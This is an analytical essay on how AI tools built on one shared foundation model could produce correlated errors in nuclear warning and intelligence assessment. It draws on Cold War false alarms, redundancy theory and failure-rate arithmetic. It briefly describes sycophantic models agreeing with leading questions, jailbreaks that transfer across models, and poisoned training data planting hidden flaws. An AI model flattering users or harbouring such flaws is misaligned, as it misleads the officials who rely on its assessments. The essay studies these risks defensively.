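# Shared AI Models and Common-Mode Failure in Nuclear Warning

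## Nuclear warning, redundancy and common-mode failure

Nuclear-armed states watch for an attack with satellites, radars, intelligence services and officers who judge what the instruments show. These warning systems can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a missed attack). Designers guard against both errors with redundancy, which means using more than one component for the same job so that the system still works if one fails. Redundancy works well when components fail for unrelated reasons, but badly against a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail from one shared cause.

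General-purpose AI may have added a new shared cause of failure. Militaries and intelligence services are building many tools on a small number of AI models, so two tools with different names in different offices can run on the same model. If an analyst uses one to check the other, the check may be less reliable than it appears, though how much less is disputed.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the American system contains more than 200 separate systems. Russia also runs a vast network dating from the Cold War. China's is simpler and newer, while India and Pakistan keep their command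 hubs close to their political centres, which raises the worry that one failure there could disable the whole network. Much of this is secret. Most of the public detail on how a warning travels is about the American system, and a good deal of it exists only because Congress investigated failures in 1979 and 1980.

### From sensor to leader

In June 1980, after two false alerts in four days, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the warning chain at the time. The hardware has changed since, but the order of the steps in the 2025 primer is much the same.

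Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then detect the missile itself, within minutes if a submarine fired it from off the American coast, and several minutes later if it is an intercontinental missile, whose flight takes about half an hour.

Software then has to identify which signals matter. In 1980 it compared each infrared signature with those from earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so somebody has to make the system sensitive enough to detect an attack without overwhelming the operators with false alarms. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

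Four command posts received the results: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and one type of coastal radar sent their data directly to all four. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so a duty officer at SAC could compare two separate computations of a submarine attack. The redundancy was only partial, because every other radar fed NORAD alone, and the other three posts saw those data only after NORAD had processed them.

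Saltini and colleagues describe decision-support tools that calculate trajectories, likely impact points and time to impact, then compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alert is genuine. Human analysts and commanders verify the output under severe time pressure.

The officers confer by telephone at three levels. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to look at unusual data. If NORAD's commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brings in the President. Few events went past the first level. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980. By the time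 the senators reported, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

A basic safeguard in this chain is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a suspected missile attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physics. The idea is that whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes a false alarm from 1960, before the United States had infrared warning satellites. A radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. The moon returns a radar echo but has no rocket plume for an infrared sensor to detect. In today's American system, according to Saltini and colleagues, an alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. This rule also means that one sensor's failure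 to detect a real attack can delay the warning.

### Warning before any launch

The warning discussed so far concerns missiles already in flight, but governments also want to know that an enemy is preparing to attack, days or weeks before anyone fires. Sources name these two kinds of warning inconsistently. National Security Archive (2019) uses "strategic warning" for intelligence that an attack is imminent, and the 2025 primer uses it for launch detection as well. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists "tactical warning" as NORAD's job. "Launch warning", for missiles in flight, and "intelligence warning", for preparations, are plainer terms.

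Intelligence warning has always been important in nuclear planning. Top American commanders wanted the option of striking first if intelligence indicated an impending Soviet attack, according to the National Security Archive. The first integrated American nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included pre-emptive as well as retaliatory strikes. In 1981, the KGB chief Yuri Andropov told his service that its main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. National Security Archive (2018) published the speech from Ukrainian KGB archives, along with evidence that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983 under cover of a NATO exercise.

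Able Archer 83 shows how intelligence warning can go wrong. The exercise's planners had introduced new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and participants several times referred to B-52 flights as nuclear "strikes". According to the National Security Archive, both matched indicators that Soviet intelligence had drawn up to detect preparations for an attack. Intelligence warning has no obvious counterpart to dual phenomenology. An intercepted message and an agent's report may reach headquarters by separate routes, but if analysts read both against the same list of indicators, a flaw in the list affects both readings.

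### Where a shared model could enter

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that the developer or its customers then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. One way to adapt a foundation model is fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on examples of a particular job, such as intelligence cables paired with good summaries. The model keeps much of what it learned in the first round, and it may keep its blind spots too. Three contractors could fine-tune the same foundation model into a translator, a summariser and a tool for checking draft assessments, and their customer might think of these as three separate systems.

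Whether three systems provide three independent checks depends on whether their errors are correlated. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. The chance that a tool and its check fail at the same moment depends heavily on how strong the correlation is.

Older equipment had a simpler form of the same problem. NORAD's communications segment ran on two computers, one handling live data and the other serving as a backup. Both were in Cheyenne Mountain, where GAO found an urgent need for an uninterruptible power supply. The backup protected NORAD if the first computer broke down, but it did little to protect against a power failure in the mountain.

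General-purpose models do not suit every step of the chain equally well. Detecting a launch is a job for narrow software, since a language model has no evident advantage in matching an infrared signature to a rocket motor. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that early-warning systems use rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Nuclear planners have historically preferred such software because its reasoning is predictable and verifiable.

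Fusion, the merging of data from many sources into one picture, is less clear-cut. NORAD's Pathfinder already combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner list it among the narrow tools. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and nobody at NORAD could see all of it together. The single picture lets operators assess threats faster, but it also makes more people depend on the same processing.

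Language models fit most naturally into the steps of nuclear warning that involve working with text: translating intercepted messages, condensing hundreds of reports into a page, reconciling reports that conflict, and writing the briefing that the officers and finally the leader will read. Most of this work belongs to intelligence warning, and some of it to the context around a launch warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He thinks people underestimate an indirect route, in which language models used elsewhere in government influence assessments that end up shaping nuclear decisions. This influence could sometimes go unattributed, so the people deciding may not know a model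 was involved. Saltini and colleagues infer, from official statements and from AI companies' work with the American nuclear laboratories, that integration into NC3 itself is probably under way, though they acknowledge that they are piecing this together from unclassified sources.

The 1983 exercise suggests what a shared error might look like. Suppose a speaker carelessly calls a bomber flight a "strike", a translation tool renders the word literally, and a summarising tool repeats the error. A cautious analyst then asks another tool, built on the same foundation model, to check the summary against the original intercept. That tool makes the same literal reading, so the summary appears to be confirmed. A human linguist might well catch the error.

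### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass missile attack. GAO reported that test scenario data had got into the computers that handled live warning. According to the National Security Archive, software was simulating a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation passed "inexplicably" into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated. In the popular version, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion.

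The same attack appeared at the same time on screens at SAC and in the Pentagon. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the warning did not look like a local glitch because it appeared in more than one place. But the agreement among the screens added no evidence of an attack, because they all showed output from the same contaminated computers. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard. Data from outside those computers ended the alarm. By the Union of Concerned Scientists' account, satellite data failed to confirm any incoming missiles about six minutes in. NORAD later got a separate $16 million test facility so that nobody would again test software on the live system.

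At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later a display in the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

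Investigators traced the fault to one integrated circuit, which GAO later priced at 46 cents. The chip was in the device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines constantly, NORAD sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see what the other command posts were seeing. When NORAD ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the false warning recurred and SAC's crews started their engines again.

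In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to President Carter, Secretary of Defense Brown (1980) wrote that officers took two to three minutes to recognise the error. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers recognised it because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers from one another.

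That last clue, disagreement between the screens, was missing in November 1979. The simulation had entered upstream of every screen, so they all showed the same coherent, simulated attack. The chip was downstream and scrambled each line separately. This difference matters for shared models because an error in a shared source can make the outputs more consistent, and people usually look for consistency when they want reassurance.

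Until June 1980, the duty officer at SAC had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. As a remedy, SAC then required him, under most conditions, to compare data directly from the sensors with data from NORAD before alerting the force.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but they questioned whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began amid stray data. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in the National Security Archive's summary, that if a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis had coincided with one of these alarms, officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. Both points seem fair, because the checks worked but conditions were relatively calm.

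The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is harder to document. The usual account rests largely on officers' recollections from years later, above all those of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer that night at a satellite control centre south of Moscow. In that account, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites registered one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The software had classified sunlight reflecting off high cloud as rocket plumes. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. Ground radars showed nothing when the missiles should have come into range.

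This time the fault was in the sensing, and a second computer working on the same satellite data would quite possibly have produced the same warning. Petrov's doubt came from his idea of how a war would begin, and the radars relied on different physics from the satellites. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors had worked properly, and the faults were in the computers behind them. The location of the fault and the way it was exposed varied, but each time the correction came from a source or a person that the fault had not affected.

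None of the three cases involved an AI model, so they apply to language models only by analogy and are not evidence of how often such models err. They do show what made a check useful. The officers who relied on those checks could know, at least roughly, what each one depended on, which was heat in one case and a radar echo in the other. This is much harder to know with software that several contractors have adapted from a foundation model. A staff officer who doubts a summary of the night's intelligence might reasonably check it with a second tool, but if both tools use the same model, the second may repeat the first one's error.

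## The case that a shared model defeats redundancy within one state

Engineers trust redundancy partly because they can multiply failure rates. If two components do the same job, each fails once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both should fail together only once in 100 million uses. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009), a study of how aviation regulators judge reliability, explains why this calculation is useful. The American regulator wants every safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no laboratory can run a test that long. So engineers measure two failure rates that are high enough to test, then multiply them to claim a reliability they could never have observed directly.

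The calculation holds only if one component's failure does not make the other's more likely. Critics of shared AI models argue that a state violates this condition when it builds several warning tools on one foundation model. Their argument extends an older one about reactors, aircraft and nuclear forces.

### Perrow and Sagan on redundancy

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that in some technologies, the parts interact in ways nobody expects, and there is so little slack between steps that a small fault spreads before anyone understands it. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen sooner or later. Backups can make this worse, because each one adds parts and requires some way of determining when it should take over. According to Downer, Perrow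 thought the Space Shuttle had so much redundancy that even its designers found its workings mysterious.

Perrow accepted that backups can help, writing that two engines are better than one and four better than two. Downer thinks even this is too simple, and illustrates why with a deliberately absurd aeroplane. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failed engine in ten explodes and destroys the aircraft. Four engines are much less likely than two to all fail, but there are twice as many to explode. The total risk is about 4% per flight with four engines and 3% with two.

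Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons. In *Limits of safety* (1995), he argued that the organisations managing them are so complex that adding redundant safety devices "often produces hidden common-mode failures". He also thought that failures spread quickly between systems, and that the parochial interests of the people involved limit what they learn from near-accidents. Downer credits Sagan with finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly caused nuclear wars. That is a stronger claim than Hart and Goldwater made about the alarms they investigated. Still, the June 1980 alarm fits the pattern, since the false warning travelled in NORAD's test messages.

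In a later article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that adding more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could backfire. The design writer Don Norman summarises the three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The first is common-mode failure. The second is shirking, where each person checks something less carefully because more people are checking it. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. The third is overcompensation, or taking more risks because the system seems safer.

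Shirking and overcompensation could both occur with AI tools. An analyst who knows that a second tool will check a translation may read it less closely, and a commander who believes that several tools have vetted a report may allow less time for human review. Both could happen even if the tools ran on different models, but they are more dangerous if the tools share a model.

Sagan acknowledged that his argument has limits. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that the argument shows only that planners need to think carefully about numbers, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards one after another to a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but it provides little evidence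 of how often the mechanism operates in real organisations.

Bunn's reply applies to AI as well. A second tool on the same model may still catch some of the first one's errors, but it probably gives the state less protection than the state expects, though how much less is unclear.

### Foundation models as shared components

The AI version of the argument goes back to Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, who introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), a broad research agenda, draws on that work. It says that because large-scale training is so expensive, many systems in use share similar or identical learned components. This makes their outputs more alike and leaves them open to correlated failures in both capability and safety. The paper also notes a possible benefit, which is that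 similar systems may cooperate more easily.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes the same problem in terms of networks. If a few models lie behind most AI applications, those models become the most heavily connected points in the network, and a flaw in one of them reaches everything built on it. The number of such models stays small because only well-resourced developers can afford to build the most advanced ones. But the paper notes that newcomers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently produced cheaper models of comparable quality. The concentration may be less permanent than the argument assumes.

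*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines layering several AI safety techniques so that one can fail without disaster. It notes that a technique that fails more often, but for different reasons from the rest, may add more safety than a better technique that fails when the others do. The same logic applies to checking a warning, where a merely competent human linguist might be a more useful second reader than another copy of the best available model.

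Few writers have applied any of this directly to nuclear systems. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that governments assess AI in nuclear command the way American regulators assess a reactor, by estimating the probability of each sequence of failures that could end in an accident. They discuss errors that spread undetected through complex systems, but they do not consider several tools built on one model. They quote General Anthony Cotton, then head of the US command responsible for nuclear forces, calling for research into the "cascading effects of AI models" and the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, concentrates on invented output, excessive trust in machines and attacks on the software. It does not list correlated failure, though it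 describes its list of risks as incomplete.

In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) comes closer, warning that critical AI systems in economic analysis, intelligence and infrastructure could all make similar errors at once because the leading models have so much in common. The post is an essay rather than a study, and it covers government as a whole. The case about nuclear warning is therefore mostly an inference from general arguments about AI, supported by what people already knew about redundancy in other machines.

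### What the tools might have in common

The most direct shared cause of failure is a shared set of weights. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Two tools with the same weights resemble the guidance computers on Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up on its first flight in 1996. In Downer's account, the software generated a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later.

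Language models are less uniform than this because they usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can give two different answers to the same question. Developers remove some of the random errors by asking a model several times and taking the most common answer, but this does not remove an error that the weights make likely every time. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether instructions that give each system a different "personality", or a round of fine-tuning, would make the systems diverse enough to avoid correlated failures.

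Models with different weights can still have learned from much of the same text. Hammond and colleagues point to the large overlap in the data that developers use, and add that models may increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. The overlap could be a particular problem for nuclear warning, because public writing about how a rival's missile units behave during exercises is scarce and much of it probably repeats a handful of sources. If one of those sources is wrong, models from several developers could absorb the same mistake. This is a plausible guess about the data.

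Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. According to prue, the leading companies' techniques for this have tended to converge. One known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If a duty officer asks a sycophantic tool whether an intercepted message confirms that an attack is coming, the officer's wording will push the tool towards yes. The same wording will push a second sycophantic tool towards yes, even if another company built it from different data.

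A faulty update is different because it can introduce an error into tools that worked properly the day before. In spring 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, excessively agreeable. OpenAI, as prue recounts, attributed this to a change in how it rewarded the model during training, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company admitted that it had no specific test for the problem before release. A military customer might avoid such a problem by running a fixed copy of the model on a classified network. But it will eventually want improvements, and if it updates every tool on the same day, it faces the same risk. Hammond and colleagues recommend introducing updates gradually, which would leave some tools on the older version while people look for faults in the new one.

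Contaminated data can affect several models at once, even when the models have little in common. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers who could approve an action if two of them agreed. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action in 97.3% of runs. Using different models with the same evidence lowered this only to 96.8%, but giving the reviewers separate paths to the evidence lowered it to 6.72%. Because the fault was programmed into the simulation, these percentages follow from its assumptions and do not measure how real models behave. Separate paths also raised the rate of disagreement between reviewers from 25.8% to 90.8% of cases, which is suggestive because disagreement between screens was one of the clues that exposed the faulty chip in June 1980.

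An adversary may also try to deceive the models. Anwar and colleagues cite several studies in which the same jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) worked on different language models. This is only indirect evidence that a decoy that fooled one tool would fool the next, because misreading a photograph is different from dropping a safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that an attacker could poison training data to plant a hidden flaw. Risk estimates should treat deception separately, because accidental errors coincide only some of the time, whereas a capable adversary would look for the errors that all the tools share.

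Most advanced models run on chips from one company, Nvidia, which prue treats as a further shared weakness. But a chip failure would often stop the tools altogether, and operators would notice that sooner than a plausible false report. People can also link components that are otherwise separate. Downer describes a Lockheed airliner on which several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same oil seals off each one. If one team tests every AI tool in a warning system, it could overlook the same flaw in all of them.

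### How much protection is lost

Reactor engineers faced this problem decades ago. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, studied the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that engineers generally had trouble assessing how common-mode failures affected redundant safety systems. A simple method that reactor safety analysts use is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that come from a cause shared with its twin and those that are its own. For two identical components,

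P(both fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

where p is the probability that one component fails and β is the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. The first term covers shared failures, which always take out both components. The second covers the coincidence of two separate failures, and here multiplication is legitimate.

Suppose each tool fails once in 1,000 uses, so p = 0.001. If the two tools were independent, β would be zero and they would fail together once in a million uses. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, β is 0.1. The first term is then 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that, so the tools fail together about once in 10,000 uses, or about 100 times as often as independent tools would. Even a β of 0.01 makes joint failure about 11 times as common as under independence.

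In the simplest form of the formula, a shared cause makes every copy fail, so adding a third copy would barely reduce the rate of joint failure. Halving β would roughly halve it. A check with a much higher error rate than the model can help as much as a second copy if its errors are independent of the model's. For example, a human reader who misses one error in ten, for reasons unrelated to the model, brings the joint failure rate to one in 10,000, the same as the second copy did.

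In their proposal, Saltini and Pan imagine a nuclear command tool that generates false threat data. A redundant system might correct the data, or human operators might check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false data becomes the basis for recommending a strike. Saltini and Pan suggest, as an example of a limit, keeping the risk of accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

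Suppose, for illustration, that the tool reports a nonexistent threat once in 100 years, that the redundant system misses one such error in 1,000, and that the operators miss one in 100. Multiplying these gives one in ten million per year, exactly at the limit. If the redundant system uses the same model as the tool and therefore misses one error in ten, the result is one in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the limit. Saltini and Pan's method can account for this if an analyst enters the probability that the second system fails given that the first already has. But the formula does not supply that probability, β, and the value of 0.1 used here is only an illustration. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a measurement from a triage system with three AI agents, where joint errors occurred at 3.53 times the rate expected if errors were independent, but nuclear warning is a very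 different setting.

The beta-factor model treats every shared failure as all or nothing. With language models, some questions are probably just harder than others, which makes every model more likely to err without guaranteeing that any of them will. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe this with a hidden factor that all the models share. For each true-or-false question, model j gets a score

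Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1−ρ) · ξⱼ

Here U is the shared factor, which can be thought of as how easy the question is for models of this kind, and ξⱼ is luck that affects only model j. Both follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve). The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the shared factor. A model answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold, which is set so that each model has an overall error rate of ε.

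Now let an unlimited number of these models vote. Their individual luck averages out, but U is the same for all of them and does not. On an easy question most of the models are right and the majority is right. On a question hard enough for each model to be more likely wrong than right, the majority is wrong, and more voters only make that outcome more certain. The majority's error rate therefore stops falling at

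Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ finds the point that has a given share below it. Turkmen and colleagues prove that even the best possible way of combining the answers has this floor, assuming that the models are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that half the statements are true. Simple majority voting among such models reaches the same limit.

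If each model has an error rate of 5% and ρ = 0.5, a majority vote still errs about 1% of the time, however many models take part. Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.645, dividing by the square root of 0.5 gives −2.326, and 1% of the normal distribution lies below that point. With three such models, the majority errs about 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% for three independent models. The minimum error rate for a group of any size depends heavily on ρ. It is roughly 0.01% when ρ is 0.2 and 3.3% when ρ is 0.8, which is not much better than a single model's 5%.

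A ρ of 0.5 is a less extreme assumption than it may sound, because it describes the hidden scores and not the errors. When one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 24% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if their errors were independent. The two models would still disagree on most of the questions that either got wrong, and someone who saw this could easily conclude that they were independent enough.

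### Four tools and one misreading

In a hypothetical case, a rival state moves some mobile missile launchers out of their garrison for annual training. An imagery-triage tool, which ranks thousands of satellite pictures by importance for analysts, puts the pictures of the launchers at the top of the queue. It labels the movement a dispersal, meaning that the missiles are being scattered so that an enemy cannot easily destroy them. Meanwhile, a speaker in an intercepted call about the same unit uses a word that can mean either "drill" or "deployment", and a translation tool translates it as "deployment".

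A third tool writes the intelligence summary, reporting that imagery and intercepts support the same conclusion. A fourth condenses the summary into a briefing for the country's leader, which states that multiple sources indicate preparations for war. All four tools run on the same base model, so the leader's four apparent confirmations may all come from one misreading.

The first two tools could go wrong together if the base model had learned a misleading association. News reports and commentary tend to mention launchers leaving their garrisons only during a crisis, so a model trained on that text might connect such movements with war more strongly than the facts justify. The third and fourth tools would share this association, so they would be unlikely to flag the summary.

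A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the leader could be misled. Suppose that, before any report arrives, the chance that the rival is preparing for war is one in 1,000. Each tool reports preparations 90% of the time when they are real and 5% of the time when they are not, so a single report multiplies the odds by 18. If four independent tools all reported preparations, the odds would rise by a factor of about 105,000, and the leader could be 99% sure. If all four reports come from the same reading, the odds should be multiplied by 18 only once, and the chance is about 1.8%.

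Some of this would happen even with four different models. The summary and the briefing depend on what the imagery and translation tools produced, and facts can get lost or distorted as text passes from one tool to the next. Hammond and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite this had fallen below 60%. GPT-3.5 is several generations old and changing the style of a text tends to lose some detail, so current tools would probably do better on a sober summary. The experiment does show that errors can accumulate along a chain without separate judgements happening to go wrong in the same way.

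A shared model makes the imagery and translation tools more likely to err in the same direction, and makes a later tool less likely to expose the error. The first effect is less certain, because reading a photograph and translating a telephone call are different tasks, and a model that does one badly may do the other well. The example depends on a mistaken expectation about the world that influences both tasks. Turkmen and colleagues, by contrast, consider models that answer the same question, where it is easier to see why errors would coincide. The argument is strongest for a tool that directly checks another tool's work, and weaker for tools that handle different kinds of evidence.

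### When both must agree and when either is enough

Correlation increases some kinds of error but not others, depending on the rule that turns two reports into one warning. A state may require both channels to report an attack before it treats the warning as real, or it may act on a report from either one.

If the system issues a warning only when both channels report an attack, a false alarm requires both to be wrong at the same time, which correlated errors make more likely. The system misses an attack if either channel fails to detect it. Correlation makes missed attacks less common, because when the channels tend to fail together, there are fewer occasions on which at least one fails. If a report from either channel is enough to issue a warning, correlation has the opposite effect. False alarms become less common, while missed attacks, which now require both channels to fail, become more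 common.

The two effects differ greatly in size. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that each channel makes each kind of error once in 1,000 times and that β is either 0 or 0.1. It shows false alarms per million occasions without an attack and missed attacks per million attacks.

| Rule | Error | Independent channels | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | False alarm | 1 | 101 |
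| Both must agree | Missed attack | 1,999 | 1,899 |
| Either is enough | False alarm | 1,999 | 1,899 |
| Either is enough | Missed attack | 1 | 101 |

Under each rule, correlation removes 100 of the common errors and adds 100 of the rare ones. That reduces the common errors by 5% but multiplies the rare ones, which the state chose its rule to prevent, by about 100.

The American requirement that two independent sensor systems detect a launch protects against false alarms, but errors common to both systems would weaken that protection. Language models are more likely to be used in intelligence warning, where the rules are looser. Andropov's order that the KGB must not miss preparations for an attack encouraged officers to act on any single indicator, which is close to a rule that one alarm is enough. For such an agency, the greater danger of a shared model would be that every tool missed the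 same attack.

Many intelligence assessments have no written rule. Officials read the reports and become more confident as more of them agree. In practice this works somewhat like requiring agreement, and it exposes them to the false alarms in the table's first row. A government that believed two channels were independent and required them to agree would have accepted nearly 2,000 missed attacks per million to reduce false alarms to one per million. With a β of 0.1, it would get 101 false alarms per million instead.

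## Whether rivals with similar models would misread events together or understand each other better

A mistaken warning in one state may also alarm its rival. A government that believes an attack is coming may disperse its bombers or send submarines to sea, and its rival's satellites and analysts will probably notice. If both governments use similar AI models to interpret such movements, pessimists expect the models to make the same errors, perhaps on the same day, leaving both governments too frightened to stop a nuclear exchange. Optimists expect the similarity to help each government predict how the other will interpret its moves, and they think rivals with very different models are in more danger.

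*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that it is too early to assess empirically how the use of AI in nuclear systems affects stability. So the debate relies on theory, much of it from the Cold War.

### How fear multiplies

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could make war more likely even if both sides calculated rationally. His fuller answer is in Schelling (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. It includes the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Each would rather that nobody fired, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

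In Schelling's first model, each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if it suffers a surprise attack, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by accident. If that chance is 20% for each, waiting is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. If either side's chance passes 50%, the other does better to attack, and since both know this, both attack. The original danger in this model is either large enough to make somebody attack or does not affect either side's choice, so mutual fear does not build up gradually.

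Schelling found the multiplying effect when he modeled each side with an imperfect warning system. For a given budget, such a system can miss fewer attacks only by raising more false alarms. A side that becomes more afraid of an attack will rationally respond on less evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which usually gives its rival a reason to respond on less evidence too.

Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts, measured by how much its chance of a mistaken attack rises for each unit rise in the other's. If the product of the two sides' reactions is below 1, they settle at a stable level of danger. If it is above 1, each side's successive increases grow larger. A rival with a more reliable warning system can be an exception to the general pattern. It is harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would do the first side more harm,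 which may make that side more cautious.

Even in the stable outcome, the two sides would be safer if both demanded more evidence, but neither gains by doing so alone. Schelling showed that if two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical warning systems, they would be best off with none, provided that they valued peace above a successful surprise attack.

AI models that interpret intelligence would affect how much evidence a government thinks it has. If a tense week led both governments' tools to rate every ambiguous report as more threatening, both governments would become readier to act at the same time, even though nobody had decided to lower the standard of evidence.

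### Two warning systems that watch each other

Late in the Cold War, the political scientist Paul Bracken argued in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become "a single gigantic nuclear system". Each side's sensors detected the other's alerts almost immediately. Commanders might not know what an alert meant, but the possible consequences were so serious that they had to take precautions. Each side could also monitor the other's warning and intelligence systems, so the two sides' systems might interact in ways nobody had planned.

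Bracken's example is from April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. From there they could have attacked bomber bases or Washington with very little warning. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to let the Soviets know it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. Bracken thought that in a crisis the same dispersal might have looked like preparation for a bomber attack.

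He compared the danger to the summer of 1914, when each European army's mobilisation prompted others and the plans included no way to reverse the process, though nothing had malfunctioned in the usual sense. He worried about several errors happening at once during a crisis, after an alert had already removed some of the system's checks. In peacetime, he thought those checks made it unlikely that one faulty chip or one flock of geese would start a nuclear war.

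Something like this happened on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. By Bracken's account, the jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. The reports were unrelated, but people took them as related because they arrived together. General Andrew Goodpaster at the White House reportedly feared that the events might set off NATO's operations plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes.

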